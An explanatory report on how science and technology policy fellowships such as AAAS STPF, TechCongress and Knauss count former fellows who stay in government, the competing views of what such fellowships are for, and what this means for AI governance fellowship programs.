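# Career outcomes of science and technology policy fellowships, and what they show for AI governance programs

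## How policy fellowships work and how their outcomes are counted

In a policy fellowship, an outside expert works in a government or policy office for a fixed term, usually one or two years. The expert supplies technical knowledge, learns how the office makes decisions, and leaves when the term ends unless they find a job there or nearby. Fellows are more senior than interns. A 2019 Congressional Research Service memorandum, reproduced in Moore's *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience* (2021), describes fellowships as mostly salaried posts of nine months or more for people with advanced degrees or substantial experience, and internships as short and often filled by students.

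Fellowship programs publish figures on where their former fellows work. Interpreting these figures requires knowing who becomes a fellow and what fellows do during the term, since both affect where they go next.

### The AAAS fellowships

The oldest large program is the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). It began in 1973 with seven fellows in congressional offices, according to AAAS's *Program History*. Scribner and Shoaf (1977) recall in *Four years of Congressional Science Fellows* that the American Physical Society chose its first fellow alongside AAAS, and that the mechanical engineers' society already had one working with Congress. About 30 partner societies take part today. Some select their own fellows. The American Geophysical Union (AGU), for example, picks and supports its own congressional fellows,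 according to its *Review Process*, while AAAS coordinates the program as a whole.

STPF now has more than 4,000 alumni, but the exact number is unclear. AAAS gives both "nearly 4,000" and 4,645 on a single page, and 4,152 on its alumni website.

Class sizes are also hard to compare, because the counts may not all include second-year fellows. In *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, a July 2024 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, the program's director said that 150 to 200 people start each year and that a class comes to about 300. The difference is presumably fellows who stay for a second year, though the interview does not explain it. The 2024–25 class had 281 members. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) gives 148 for 2025–26 but does not specify whether that includes second-year fellows. The class roughly halved in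 a year if it does; otherwise, the intake was just below its usual range. Of the 148, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, including six in a special cohort for artificial intelligence. Six more joined a new pilot that places scientists outside the federal government, in nonprofits, companies and think tanks. The other two were a fellow at the Federal Judicial Center and a Roger Revelle fellow.

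Most fellows hold a doctorate, but engineers with a master's degree and three years of professional experience may also apply. All fellows must be US citizens. They have ranged in age from their late twenties to their early seventies, so a class can include new PhDs, professors on sabbatical and retired engineers. The *2018-2022 Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report* from All Native Managed Services, the contractor that employed the fellows at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then one of the host agencies, gives the fullest account of how AAAS selects fellows.

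AAAS staff first screen out applications that fail the formal criteria. Three former fellows then score each remaining application. AAAS converts their marks to z-scores, which measure how far each mark is above or below the average relative to the typical spread, and uses these to pick about three candidates per slot. At least four members of a selection committee score this smaller group again. The committee, which includes people from universities, agencies, companies and nonprofits as well as AAAS staff and alumni, then interviews about two candidates per slot online and ranks them. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applicants also write a policy memo and present it in the interview, and AAAS does not release its acceptance rate.

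AAAS calls its top-ranked candidates finalists, but they do not yet have a fellowship. Finalists for the executive branch interview during a week in April with offices that want a fellow, and only those who receive and accept a suitable offer start work in September. Finalists who did not become fellows are a useful group for comparing careers, because they passed the same tests as the fellows but did not get the placement.

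Fellows and offices choose each other. The agreement that applicants sign, AAAS's *Step 7*, requires fellows to be "free agents who make their own choice about accepting an offered placement", and Alexander said that AAAS works hard to keep funders from telling fellows what to work on. Each fellow therefore starts in an office that looked congenial and that wanted them, which alone probably makes a later job offer more likely than if AAAS assigned people at random.

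An STPF year runs from September 1 to August 31. Most State Department assignments can be extended by up to 12 months, according to the department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*, and USAID fellows also described a two-year maximum. After a two-week orientation, fellows join their host office, which is the congressional office, committee or agency unit that agreed to take them. AAAS's *Expectations of STPF Staff* gives fellows 45 days to negotiate a "Fellowship Impact Plan", a set of written goals for the year. At USAID, a mentor on the agency's permanent staff assigned the fellow's daily work, which included leading programs and research, training colleagues and helping with analysis. Once a year, an AAAS program manager met with the mentor alone, then with both, then with the fellow alone, so that each could raise complaints about the other privately.

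Some entry rules affect what fellows do next. Permanent federal employees cannot apply, but postdoctoral researchers and contract staff at federal agencies can, and for them a government job after the fellowship is a smaller change than the word "retention" suggests. Professors can take a sabbatical and return to their posts, whereas AAAS requires fellows from the private sector to resign before they start. A class with many professors would therefore tend to send more people back to their old employers than a class with many new PhDs, even if both had the same experience in Washington.

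### TechCongress

TechCongress fellowships are only for technologists and place them only in Congress. Its founder, Travis Moore, was an aide to Representative Henry Waxman in 2013, when the House was about to vote on a cybersecurity bill. Moore needed to know what anonymizing data meant in practice, found nobody on the congressional staff who could help, and asked a technology company's lobbyist instead. By 2021 Moore estimated that fewer than twenty of Congress's nearly 3,500 legislative staff had a background in technology.

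TechCongress does not require a doctorate. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes an early-career track of about 11 months for people with two to six years of experience, and a senior track of about 13 months for those with eight or more. Reviewers first read the applications without names, then hold two rounds of interviews and check references. New fellows spend three weeks in orientation and the next three finding a member of Congress or a committee to work for. Early-career fellows then report to a senior staffer, research issues, prepare hearings and help write legislation, on a stipend equivalent to $78,000 a year, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*. The program is much smaller than STPF. It has had nearly 140 fellows since 2015, including 15 who started in January 2026, according to Khan (2026) in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment &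 Selections*.

AI policy fellowships, which recruit people mainly to work on AI governance, copy this model. Under the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, for instance, experts spend up to two years in federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks.

### What a retention figure counts

Suppose a fellowship program has 100 former fellows. Three years after their terms ended, 25 are permanent staff in the institution where they served, 25 work elsewhere in government, 35 work on policy at think tanks or nonprofits, and 15 are back in research or industry.

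A *conversion* is a fellow's move into a permanent staff job at the institution where the fellow served. This program's conversion rate is 25%. A *retention rate* is the share of former fellows in a stated kind of job at a stated time. This program's retention rate is 50% if any government job counts and 85% if any policy work counts. All three rates come from the same careers, and a program could report any of them with a phrase like "stayed on after the fellowship".

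Real programs use different definitions. When Alexander says fellows stay in government, she includes local and regional government as well as federal. TechCongress tells applicants that about a third of fellows stay in the legislative or executive branch, while its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* uses a narrower measure, counting 30 of 123 who became full-time congressional staff. "Policy work" is the most loosely defined category. TechCongress describes the fellows who return to industry as taking "more policy-oriented roles" there. If 10 of the 15 people in the invented program who left for research or industry now handle policy for their employers, counting them raises the program's figure from 85% to 95%.

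When a program places fellows both inside and outside government, its conversion rate doesn't measure how many people it has brought into public service. A fellow who spends the year at a think tank and then joins its staff counts as a conversion but has not entered government.

The 25%, 50% and 85% are a snapshot taken three years after the fellowship. Suppose that 15 of the 50 people now outside government first spent a year or two in a government job. Then 65% of the cohort have worked in government at some point since the fellowship, although only 50% do so now. That cumulative share can rise over time but cannot fall, whereas a snapshot can do either. Alexander, for example, would be counted differently under the two measures. Her fellowship began in 2009 in the office that sets grant policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). She joined the NIH staff, finished as a program director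 in another part of the agency, and left after about a decade for a nonprofit foundation and then AAAS. She counts as a conversion and as someone who has worked in government since the fellowship, but a snapshot from 2024 would put her outside government.

Programs that measure outcomes from the first day of a fellowship will also get different results from those that measure from the last. A fellow who renews for a second year is still in the host office 12 months after arriving, but has no permanent job there. At USAID, many second-year fellows left before the year ended to start their next position.

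The counts also depend on which alumni the program reaches and which of them reply. AAAS relies on its alumni to keep their profiles up to date and to answer its requests for feedback. In AAAS's *May June 2019 Fellowship Focus* (2019), the director asked them to watch for a message about updating their email addresses ahead of a survey. People who still work near the program are probably easier to find and more willing to reply than someone who went back to a laboratory ten years ago. Suppose that only 60 of the 100 invented fellows answer, and that those who left policy are the least likely to do so.

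| Where the former fellows work | All 100 | The 60 who answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff where they served | 25 | 20 |
| Elsewhere in government | 25 | 15 |
| Policy work at think tanks or nonprofits | 35 | 21 |
| Research or industry | 15 | 4 |

Among those who answer, the conversion rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The share in government is 35 out of 60, or 58%, and the share in any policy work is 56 out of 60, or 93%. Counting only respondents raises each figure by about eight points, even though no fellow has changed jobs.

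A reader who has only the survey cannot correct for this, but can work out how large the error might be. Of the 60 fellows who replied, 35 work in government. The true share among all 100 is therefore between 35%, if none of the other 40 work in government, and 75%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, and a good guess about who fails to reply would narrow the range a great deal, but the survey alone cannot narrow it. Dividing the 35 by all 100 alumni doesn't solve the problem, because it counts everyone who didn't reply as having left government and so gives the lowest possible figure.

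These calculations require the number of people who answered. The AAAS alumni website reports that 76% "continued to advocate for specific policy" but doesn't give the number of alumni asked or the number who replied, so the 76% could describe about three thousand people or a few hundred.

In a small program, even a complete count can mislead. In a class of 15 fellows, one person's job change moves the retention rate by almost seven percentage points, so a difference between two consecutive classes may reflect only a couple of individual decisions.

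Even a complete count with clear definitions doesn't show the *counterfactual*, which is what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. If 50 of 100 fellows work in government afterward, but 30 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the program added 20 people to government, not 50.

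## Competing views of what a fellowship should achieve

The people who run, fund and criticize fellowships disagree about what the programs are for, and so about whether 20 extra people in government is a good result. Some want fellows to stay in government, while others are just as pleased when fellows return to research or industry. Critics of private funding might even see a high retention rate as a bad sign. A separate, methodological objection is that outcome figures prove little because programs choose people who already wanted to work in public service.

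### Fellowships as a way into government

A fellowship meant to bring experts into government succeeds when they stay there. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) describes "building an enduring pipeline of civic technologists" as core to the organization's mission, and introduces five fellows who had just taken full-time jobs in Congress.

The argument for permanent staff is that serious legislative work often takes longer than a fellowship. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's 16-month investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook, in which staff collected almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. TechCongress' *About Us* lists help with drafting the subcommittee's report among its fellows' achievements, but the investigation lasted longer than either of TechCongress'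 fellowships, so permanent staff had to finish it. House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023, and most of the drop came in 1995, when a new Republican majority cut committee staff by about a third. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) quotes Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, as saying that bringing in people who leave after a year or two is "not really directly addressing the problem".

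TechCongress expects a good fellow to help change how Congress hires, as well as serve one office. Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, an evaluation that Moore helped to plan, sets out its theory of change. A fellow shows an office how useful a technologist can be, the office creates a permanent technology policy position, and in time Congress hires technologists without outside help. The clearest success is an office that keeps its own fellow, as Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz had done by 2018. The Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2021), a description of one of its grants to the program, says the program will have succeeded when Congress is solving its own shortage of technologists and "TechCongress is no longer necessary".

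By that standard, the number of conversions is an incomplete measure, because a fellow can take a staff job that already existed. Of the five fellows from 2025, one became a technical policy advisor to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, a title that suggests a specialist post. Another became a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covering labor, trade and consumer protection as well as emerging technologies. That looks like an ordinary congressional job filled by a technologist. Congress gains from both, but only the specialist post clearly fits the theory. If an office lets its fellow go and then hires a different technologist, the fellowship has worked as the theory predicts, but the conversion rate doesn't rise.

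A better measure would be the number of technically trained people on the congressional staff, whether or not they were ever fellows. Scribner and Shoaf attempted something like this in 1977. Their estimates imply that about 20 professional staff had a doctorate or medical degree in 1971, and they counted about 50 identifiable scientists in 1977. They thought the program might have led Congress to hire many of the scientists it employed directly. But the 1977 figure includes the fellows then serving, and the two figures count slightly different groups.

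Even a very useful fellow may not lead to a permanent post. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third are able to, and cited tight budgets. News coverage may also affect hiring more than anything fellows do. One supervisor told Shorr that offices would hire more technologists as the media covered technology more, because politicians chase the news. If so, a rise in hiring after a year of headlines about AI wouldn't show that fellows had persuaded offices to hire.

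### Fellowships as circulation

Scribner and Shoaf, who worked for AAAS and the American Physical Society, were content for most fellows to leave Congress. About a third had stayed on the congressional staff, while most had returned to jobs outside both government and Washington. Scribner and Shoaf called this balance "an ideal match with the purposes of the program".

The sponsors had published two purposes in 1973. One was to help government use scientific knowledge more effectively. Some people called this the "arrogant" purpose because it assumed that scientists had expertise Congress needed. The other was to educate scientists about policymaking and show both sides what they could gain from working together. This was the "humble" purpose because it recognized that scientists had much to learn.

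The humble purpose makes it valuable for fellows to leave government. A physicist who spends a year in the Senate and returns to a university can tell colleagues whom to approach in Congress, and when. Scribner and Shoaf thought that decision-makers often acted on poor information because the outsiders who could have helped didn't know when to step in. They expected the scientific community to benefit most from the program in the end. Rotation can also serve the arrogant purpose, since each new fellow brings recent knowledge of a field.

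This leads to different views on whether a program should eventually end. Hewlett hopes TechCongress will become unnecessary. Scribner and Shoaf also hoped Congress would start hiring scientists itself, but argued that, whatever Congress did, the scientific community would still need a small number of independently chosen fellows, almost all of whom would leave Washington.

Sponsors and hosts still describe their aims in similar terms. APS's *Congressional Science Fellowship* presents the program as a public service to lawmakers that also helps physicists communicate with the federal government. The National Science Foundation, which hosts STPF fellows, says it wants the placement to "inform future career decisions" but doesn't specify what those decisions should be. Alexander gave a related reason for leaving the NIH. She told *Issues in Science and Technology* that someone who understood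 the federal government could be useful in another sector, because government can't solve every problem alone.

TechCongress also accepts part of this view. One of its stated objectives is to develop leaders who can bridge government and the technology sector. In New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021), Moore counted as successes fellows who had returned to industry in senior roles, including the head of security for Google Chrome. Moore argued that senior jobs at large technology companies are in many ways policymaking jobs, because so much of society depends on what the companies build.

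Under the circulation view, almost any career can count as a success. If staying and returning are both good, no retention rate could show that a program had failed. Scribner and Shoaf didn't explain what balance would be less than ideal, and they reported without concern that physicists stayed far more often than other fellows.

A fairer test would be whether former fellows pass on what they learned. The 1977 article names three former fellows, Benjamin Cooper, Richard Werthamer and Allan Hoffman, who had become active in the American Physical Society's governance and policy work. At the time, Cooper and Hoffman worked for Senate committees and Werthamer for a New York State energy agency. All three could share their experience with other physicists, though none had gone back to a laboratory. Apparently, people who stay in government can serve the humble purpose too.

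### The selection objection

Both views attribute a fellow's later career to the fellowship. The selection objection is that the same people might have had similar careers anyway. The way programs choose fellows gives this objection some force, though it is a point about method and no organization has taken it up as a cause.

The American Physical Society originally asked for "a strong interest and some experience" in applying science to social problems, and described this as perhaps the most important requirement. Moore told New America that TechCongress asks applicants how they would use the fellowship to "fundamentally reshape the arc of their career". Applicants who answer convincingly have presumably already considered changing careers.

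Some fellows describe themselves this way. Alexander first applied to STPF around 2006 and didn't get in. She then took a second postdoctoral position, told the lab she wouldn't become an academic researcher, and planned to leave the bench "no matter what". Another fellow told Tawanda Johnson of APS News that her interest had moved toward policy during her PhD and that the fellowship was "the perfect way" to make the change.

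But deciding to leave research isn't the same as deciding to enter government. Alexander said she didn't know what she would do instead, so the fellowship may well explain why she spent the next decade at the NIH. The objection is harder to apply to Cooper. Iowa State University was going to give him tenure when he returned from his fellowship in 1975, but he accepted a Senate committee's offer of a permanent job, believing he was giving up any chance of becoming a physics professor. It's hard to see how he would have got that job without the fellowship. Shorr also found that many TechCongress fellows were new to policy and politics when they arrived.

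These stories can't show how common each kind of fellow is. Without a comparison between fellows and finalists, a high retention rate could come from changing people's careers or from picking people who were already likely to stay. Similarly, an engineer who returns to industry in a senior job after a year in Congress might have gotten one anyway.

Programs also have a reason to claim credit for good outcomes. TechCongress' job notice *Vice President of Expansion* lists "fellows hired into staff roles" among the proof points that will support its fundraising. Shorr wrote that the 2018 evaluation did not probe for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would. These are reasons to be careful about the causal claims that accompany the counts, though the counts themselves may still be accurate.

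### The funding objection

Fellows work in public offices, but private organizations often pay them. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico report, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said most people would worry if large banks funded Banking Committee staff. He saw the same conflict of interest when technology companies help pay for fellows who work on technology, and proposed that fellows not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of who backs the fellows.

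Stretton and Skaggs were discussing the fellowship itself, but their argument also applies to what happens afterward. When a fellow joins the permanent staff, Congress takes over the salary and the direct conflict ends. But the funder still helped determine what kind of expert Congress employs, and that effect lasts as long as the job. If a program's choice of people or subjects favors its funders, a high conversion rate makes the bias last longer.

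Programs usually reply that their funders have no control over fellows. When technology companies helped to pay for AAAS's first AI cohort, AAAS said that they could not influence who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Horizon's director said that its fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". TechCongress has the most detailed rules:

- It takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, although Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was its initial financier.
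- No single funder may provide more than 25% of its budget.
- Funders have no influence over the selection, training or placement of fellows.
- The organization takes no policy positions, and it avoids applicants with narrow interests or agendas.

Moore also argues that Congress would be more exposed to lobbying without fellows, who can act as "firmer checks on special interests". Shorr's interviews offer some support for this. Fellows and their supervisors said that fellows were especially helpful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors because they could tell when a technical claim was wrong. Some critics of corporate money accept part of this defense. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center policy group, called fellowships that carry a company's name almost certainly unethical, but described TechCongress and AAAS fellowships as a valuable stopgap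 while committees rebuild their expertise.

Rules like these can prevent a funder from choosing a particular fellow or office, but not from choosing a subject. A donor who pays for AI fellows, for example, gives Congress more help with AI but not with housing. A 25% cap guarantees at least four funders, but they could all want the same thing. Refusing corporate money doesn't end suspicion either. InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*, a critical profile, calls TechCongress's early backer New America left-of-center and contrasts the program's claim to be nonpartisan with Moore's background as a Democratic aide. TechCongress replies that in recent years it has placed equal numbers of fellows with each party.

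Stretton's rule would be hard to apply narrowly, because scientific societies have interests too. Scribner and Shoaf wrote that such groups had "a vital stake in the legislative process" but were poor at making their positions known to legislators. Advocates of circulation would say that a fellowship that corrects this weakness educates scientists, but a critic could say that it trains a profession to lobby.

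### What would favor each view

A high conversion rate supports the entry-route view more if offices are creating technology posts than if fellows are filling jobs that would have existed anyway. A low rate could mean either that offices didn't value their fellows or that they couldn't afford to keep them. The circulation view would be hard to defend if nearly all fellows stayed and had little further contact with their old field.

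Whether fellowships cause people to enter government matters most to the entry-route view. If finalists end up in government about as often as fellows do, the selection objection is largely right, and retention is weak evidence of what the program added. Fellows might still have done useful work during the year. If fellows enter government much more often, supporters can credit the program with the difference, though critics of its funding would see that as a reason for closer scrutiny.

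Evidence that fellows shape legislation would support both the entry-route view and the funding objection, because a funder with an agenda benefits only if fellows have influence. A program can't easily tell donors that its fellows change laws while telling critics that they only assist. Separating the two would require knowing whether fellows' work tends to favor their funders.

Going back to science counts as a success if former fellows then do things that their colleagues don't, such as advising officials or helping other scientists contact them. If they mostly resume their old work, moving into a policy career is the better measure. The risk to fellows' own careers also matters. 80,000 Hours warns that a year in government may make it harder to return to academia.

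AI could change several of these answers. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign ...*, reported in October that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI, and that Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire the first. This understates the expertise available to Congress, because most technical knowledge comes from committee staff. Still, it suggests that several years of AI fellows haven't yet persuaded House members to create the specialist posts in their own offices that TechCongress's theory would predict. If expertise is unusually scarce in AI, each fellow who stays is more valuable, which favors the entry-route view. If AI differs mainly because funders have more at stake in the rules that fellows help to write, the same retention rate should cause more concern than in an older science program.

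## How many fellows stay in government and how many leave

By most counts since 1977, between a fifth and just over a third of fellows placed in Congress stay on its staff. The share is about half when a program also counts other government or policy work, or places most of its fellows in agencies. Most of these figures describe the first job after the fellowship, and programs have published very little about later careers.

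### Fellows who served in Congress

The earliest count, also one of the most complete, covers the 37 fellows who had finished a year in Congress by January 1, 1977. Scribner and Shoaf reported that 18 of them (49%) had chosen careers in public policy or public service, 17 had gone back to their previous positions, and two had done something else. The same article also gives a figure of 45%, which matches neither 17 nor 18 out of 37, and doesn't explain the difference.

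The 37 were everyone who had finished, so the 49% is exact for that group, but it is a much rougher estimate of what the program would usually produce. If the 37 are treated as a sample of the people who might have become fellows, the 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 64%.

According to Scribner and Shoaf, about 35% of the fellows, or roughly 13 people, stayed on the congressional staff. Of the 17 physicists who had held fellowships, ten had taken permanent staff jobs. If all 17 had finished by then, only about three of the other 20 fellows stayed, so physicists stayed at about four times the rate of everyone else. Scribner and Shoaf guessed that physicists were in more demand for the best staff jobs. Whatever the reason, a class with fewer physicists would probably have had a lower retention rate, even if the program had otherwise been the same.

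"Staff" may also include people who did not work for a committee or a member of Congress. Of the 15 former fellows the article lists individually, ten were then working for Congress. Six worked for a committee or a member, and four worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress. If these ten are the physicists counted as staff, 35% of the physicists joined a committee or a member's office, not 59%.

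The next published figure is similar but less precise. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1991) reported more than 450 congressional fellows since 1973 and estimated that about a third typically stayed on "for varying lengths of time". Someone who stayed for three months to finish a bill would count the same as someone who made a career in Congress. More than 90 congressional offices had asked for a fellow that year, and only 23 fellows were available. But an outside sponsor paid for each fellow, so an office could want a fellow without having the money to hire another staff member.

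*Congressional fellows bridge science and policy* (Physics Today, 2006) also gives an estimate of roughly a third, but for congressional fellows who had stayed in policy over the years. Another third had returned to academia, and the rest had gone in new directions. Of the four fellows from the previous year whom the article describes, two had joined the Science and Technology Policy Institute, where they studied American competitiveness and federal research spending. One had another fellowship, at the Forest Service, and one was looking for a technology job in San Francisco. Three of the four had stayed in policy, but none had joined the congressional staff.

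Individual societies' records show how often fellows leave Congress but stay in government. MRS Bulletin's *20 years of Congressional Fellows* (2015) lists the current employers of all 26 fellows whom the Materials Research Society had co-sponsored since 1995. Half of them worked in federal bodies:

- Seven worked for executive agencies, including four at USAID.
- Three worked for Congress.
- Three held further temporary fellowships, at least two of them in federal departments.

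Half of these fellows were in the federal government, but only 12% were congressional staff, so counting congressional staff alone would miss most of those in government. Of the others, nine worked for companies or for themselves. The remaining four either worked at a national laboratory, a California state agency or an international organization, or had no employer listed yet.

None of the 26 was working at a university in 2015. By contrast, POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* quotes the Society for Research in Child Development as saying that about half of its congressional fellows begin or return to academic careers. The two societies recruit from different fields, and materials scientists probably have more job options in industry than child development researchers do. An average across all the sponsoring societies would hide this difference.

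### TechCongress

TechCongress has given several inconsistent counts of fellows who became congressional staff. The discrepancies begin in 2022, when the Knight Foundation gave the program $2.5 million to place up to 120 more fellows. TechCongress reposted two news stories about the grant on its recruitment page. MeriTalk reported that 15 of the first 65 fellows had moved into full-time roles, while FedScoop reported that about 20 had stayed. The program hoped that a third of the new fellows would move into full-time roles.

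By December 2025 TechCongress had placed 130 fellows, twice its 2022 total, and counted 35 who had become congressional staff. Whether the share of fellows who become staff has risen depends on which of the 2022 stories gives the right number for that year. If it was 15, the share rose from 23% of the first 65 fellows to 31% of the next 65. If it was 20, the share fell from 31% to 23%. Both calculations assume that all the fellows who became staff later were from the second 65.

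TechCongress's conversion rate rose from 24% in mid-2025 (30 of 123 fellows) to 27% in December (35 of 130), but this may not be a real improvement. The mid-2025 total presumably included the 14 fellows of the 2025 class, who were still serving and hadn't yet had a chance to convert. Without them, the earlier rate was 28% (30 of 109).

The five new staff members in December appear to have come from that class of 14. If so, the conversion rate was 36%, slightly above the target, but with so few people the 95% interval is about 16% to 61%.

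TechCongress's latest count, in a 2026 job notice, is lower than the 35 in its December post. TechCongress now reports that 31 of the more than 146 fellows it has placed, or about 21%, were hired as full-time congressional staff. The number of fellows ever hired can't fall, so TechCongress may have reused old text, adopted a stricter definition, or stopped counting people who have since left Congress. The December post describes all 35 as "serving as staffers", but TechCongress reached that number by adding five to the previous total, which would be correct only if nobody had left.

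Joel Burke began a TechCongress fellowship with Representative August Pfluger in January 2022, later advised Senator Rounds's office on AI, and now works for Mozilla. If Burke is among the 35, at least one of them is no longer on congressional staff.

In its description on a job board, TechCongress also says that more than two-thirds of fellows stay in the public sector, but it gives no date or number of people counted. It tells applicants that about a third stay in the legislative or executive branch. Two-thirds of 123 fellows would be 82 people, and a third would be 41. If both claims covered the same fellows, the 41 public-sector fellows outside those two branches would have to work mainly in state or local government, or "public sector" would have to include organizations outside government. Until TechCongress explains the difference, the two-thirds figure isn't a reliable measure of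 how many fellows stay in government.

### Programs that mainly use executive agencies

AAAS publishes proportions for STPF as a whole, but no counts. AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources* reports that about half of each class is in "the policy arena" at the end of the fellowship. The rest split evenly between returning to their old field and trying something new.

80,000 Hours' *American with a science PhD?*, written when the program had about 3,000 alumni, quotes an older AAAS statement that 40–50% of fellows work in policy in the year after the fellowship, 20–25% return to their old sector, and 20–25% move to a new opportunity. These shares add up to 80% at the bottom of their ranges and to 100% only at the top, where they match the half, quarter and quarter that AAAS now uses. "About half" may therefore be the same data rounded up.

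The older statement also describes the policy jobs as "not necessarily in federal government", so the share of fellows who stay in government must be lower than the share who stay in policy. AAAS hasn't published how much lower.

Descriptions of what STPF fellows did after serving at USAID and NSF are too vague to calculate the share who stayed in government. All Native Managed Services wrote that USAID had directly hired "a number of fellows" out of the 133 who served there between 2018 and 2022. NSF, which has hosted more than 395 fellows since 2000, says "many" go on to federal, nonprofit or private organizations while others return to academia.

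Sea Grant, a federal program for marine and coastal research, has published a fuller breakdown for its Knauss Marine Policy Fellowship, which has placed students in Congress and executive agencies since 1979. *Knauss Marine Policy Fellowship* (2017) reports that 55% of former fellows work in government, with 31% at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), 16% elsewhere in the federal government and 8% in state or local government. Another 16% are in academia, 15% in environmental groups and 14% in business. Sea Grant's *John A. Knauss Marine Policy Fellowship Program* (2018) put the federal share at about 50%, with a note that its numbers were approximate.

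This figure is probably higher than the equivalent for STPF, but Knauss fellows come to Washington as students, so fewer have an old job to return to, and about two-thirds served in agencies.

The data are also rough. The 2017 percentages add up to 100 with no category for unknown jobs, so Sea Grant either traced all 1,175 fellows or, more likely, left out the ones it couldn't find. The two versions of its February 2018 fact sheet also give different numbers of fellows placed in Congress, 389 and 272. If Sea Grant has trouble counting where its fellows served, its figures for where they work now may also be inaccurate.

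### Which figures can be compared

Programs and observers have used at least six definitions of staying.

| Fellows and date | Source | People counted | What counts as staying | Stayed | Went back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional, 1977 | Scribner and Shoaf | 37 | Policy or public-service career | 49% (18); also given as 45% | 46% (17), to previous position |
| Congressional, 1977 | Scribner and Shoaf | Apparently 37 | Congressional staff | About 35% | Not given |
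| Physicists in Congress, 1977 | Scribner and Shoaf | 17 | Permanent staff job | 59% (10) | Not given |
| Congressional, 1991 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | More than 450 | Any further time in Congress | About a third | Not given |
| Congressional, 2006 | Physics Today | Not given | Policy work | About a third | About a third, to academia |
| Materials Research Society, 2015 | MRS Bulletin | 26 | Current federal post, including fellowships | 50% (13) | None listed at a university |
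| TechCongress, mid-2025 | TechCongress | 123 | Ever on congressional staff | 24% (30) | Not given |
| TechCongress, December 2025 | TechCongress | 130 | Ever on congressional staff | 27% (35) | Not given |
| TechCongress, 2026 | TechCongress | More than 146 | Hired as congressional staff | About 21% (31) | Not given |
| TechCongress, undated | TechCongress | Not given | "Public sector" | Over two-thirds | Not given |
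| All STPF, older figure | AAAS, quoted by 80,000 Hours | Not given | Policy work in the following year | 40–50% | 20–25%, to old sector |
| All STPF, current figure | AAAS | Not given | Policy work at the end of the fellowship | About half | About a quarter, to old field |
| Knauss, 2017 | Sea Grant | Up to 1,175 | Current federal job | 47% | 16% in academia |
| Knauss, 2018 | Sea Grant | Up to 1,231 | Current federal job | About 50% | Not given |

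The figures for congressional staff are the easiest to compare. About a third of fellows from the older congressional fellowships stayed in Congress, compared with between a fifth and a little over a quarter of TechCongress fellows. These figures don't show that TechCongress does worse, because the 1991 estimate counted short stays and the 1977 estimate may have counted jobs at the Office of Technology Assessment. The TechCongress sample is also small, and the 95% interval for 35 out of 130 fellows runs from about 20% to 35%, which includes a third.

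The figures of a third in 2006 and a half on the AAAS website today don't show that more fellows now stay in policy, because they cover different groups. The 2006 figure covers only fellows in Congress, while the current one covers every STPF fellow, most of whom work in executive agencies. Of the 255 fellows in the 2011–12 class, for example, AAAS counted 220 in the executive branch and 35 in Congress.

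With that mix, half of all fellows would stay in policy if a third of the congressional fellows and 53% of the executive-branch fellows did. AAAS's overall share could therefore have risen from a third to a half because it added agency placements, with no change among its congressional fellows. The overall share is a poor measure of what congressional fellows do, because if all of them in the 2011–12 class had left policy, the share for the class would have fallen from a half by less than five percentage points.

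Whether the share of fellows going into policy or public service has risen also depends on the starting date. In 1977, 49% of congressional fellows had done so, about the same as the half that AAAS reports now, so there is no rise from that date. The 2006 estimate of a third is at the bottom of the uncertainty range for the 1977 figure, so the apparent fall between 1977 and 2006 could be chance.

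AAAS could settle the question for congressional fellows by publishing their outcomes separately. At the current class size, it would need to combine roughly four years of fellows in each period, because reliably telling a true rate of a third from a true rate of a half takes about 135 people per period.

The share of fellows who return has changed more clearly. In 1977, 46% had returned to their previous positions and 5% had done something new. AAAS now reports about a quarter in each group. Some of this change comes from wording, since a professor who moves to a different university has returned to a field but not to a position.

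But fellows' backgrounds have probably changed as well. About 65% of the early fellows came from academic settings, and some, like Benjamin Cooper, had a post waiting for them. Of the six new fellows Physics Today profiled in 2006, at least four had finished their doctorates that year. A new PhD can join a university after the fellowship but has no earlier career to resume.

### After the first job

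The Materials Research Society's list is the best evidence on what happens later, although it covers only 26 fellows. Seventeen of them had finished their fellowships at least five years before the list appeared, and seven of those 17 (41%) worked for the federal government in 2015. Three of the seven worked in Congress. One was Michal Freedhoff, who had started a fellowship with Edward Markey in 1996 and was again working for Markey, by then a senator.

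Among the nine more recent fellows, six were in federal posts, but three of the six were on further temporary fellowships. A survey taken soon after the fellowship would count those three as still in government, which could make early retention rates look better than later ones. However, with groups of only 17 and nine, the difference between 41% and 67% could easily be due to chance.

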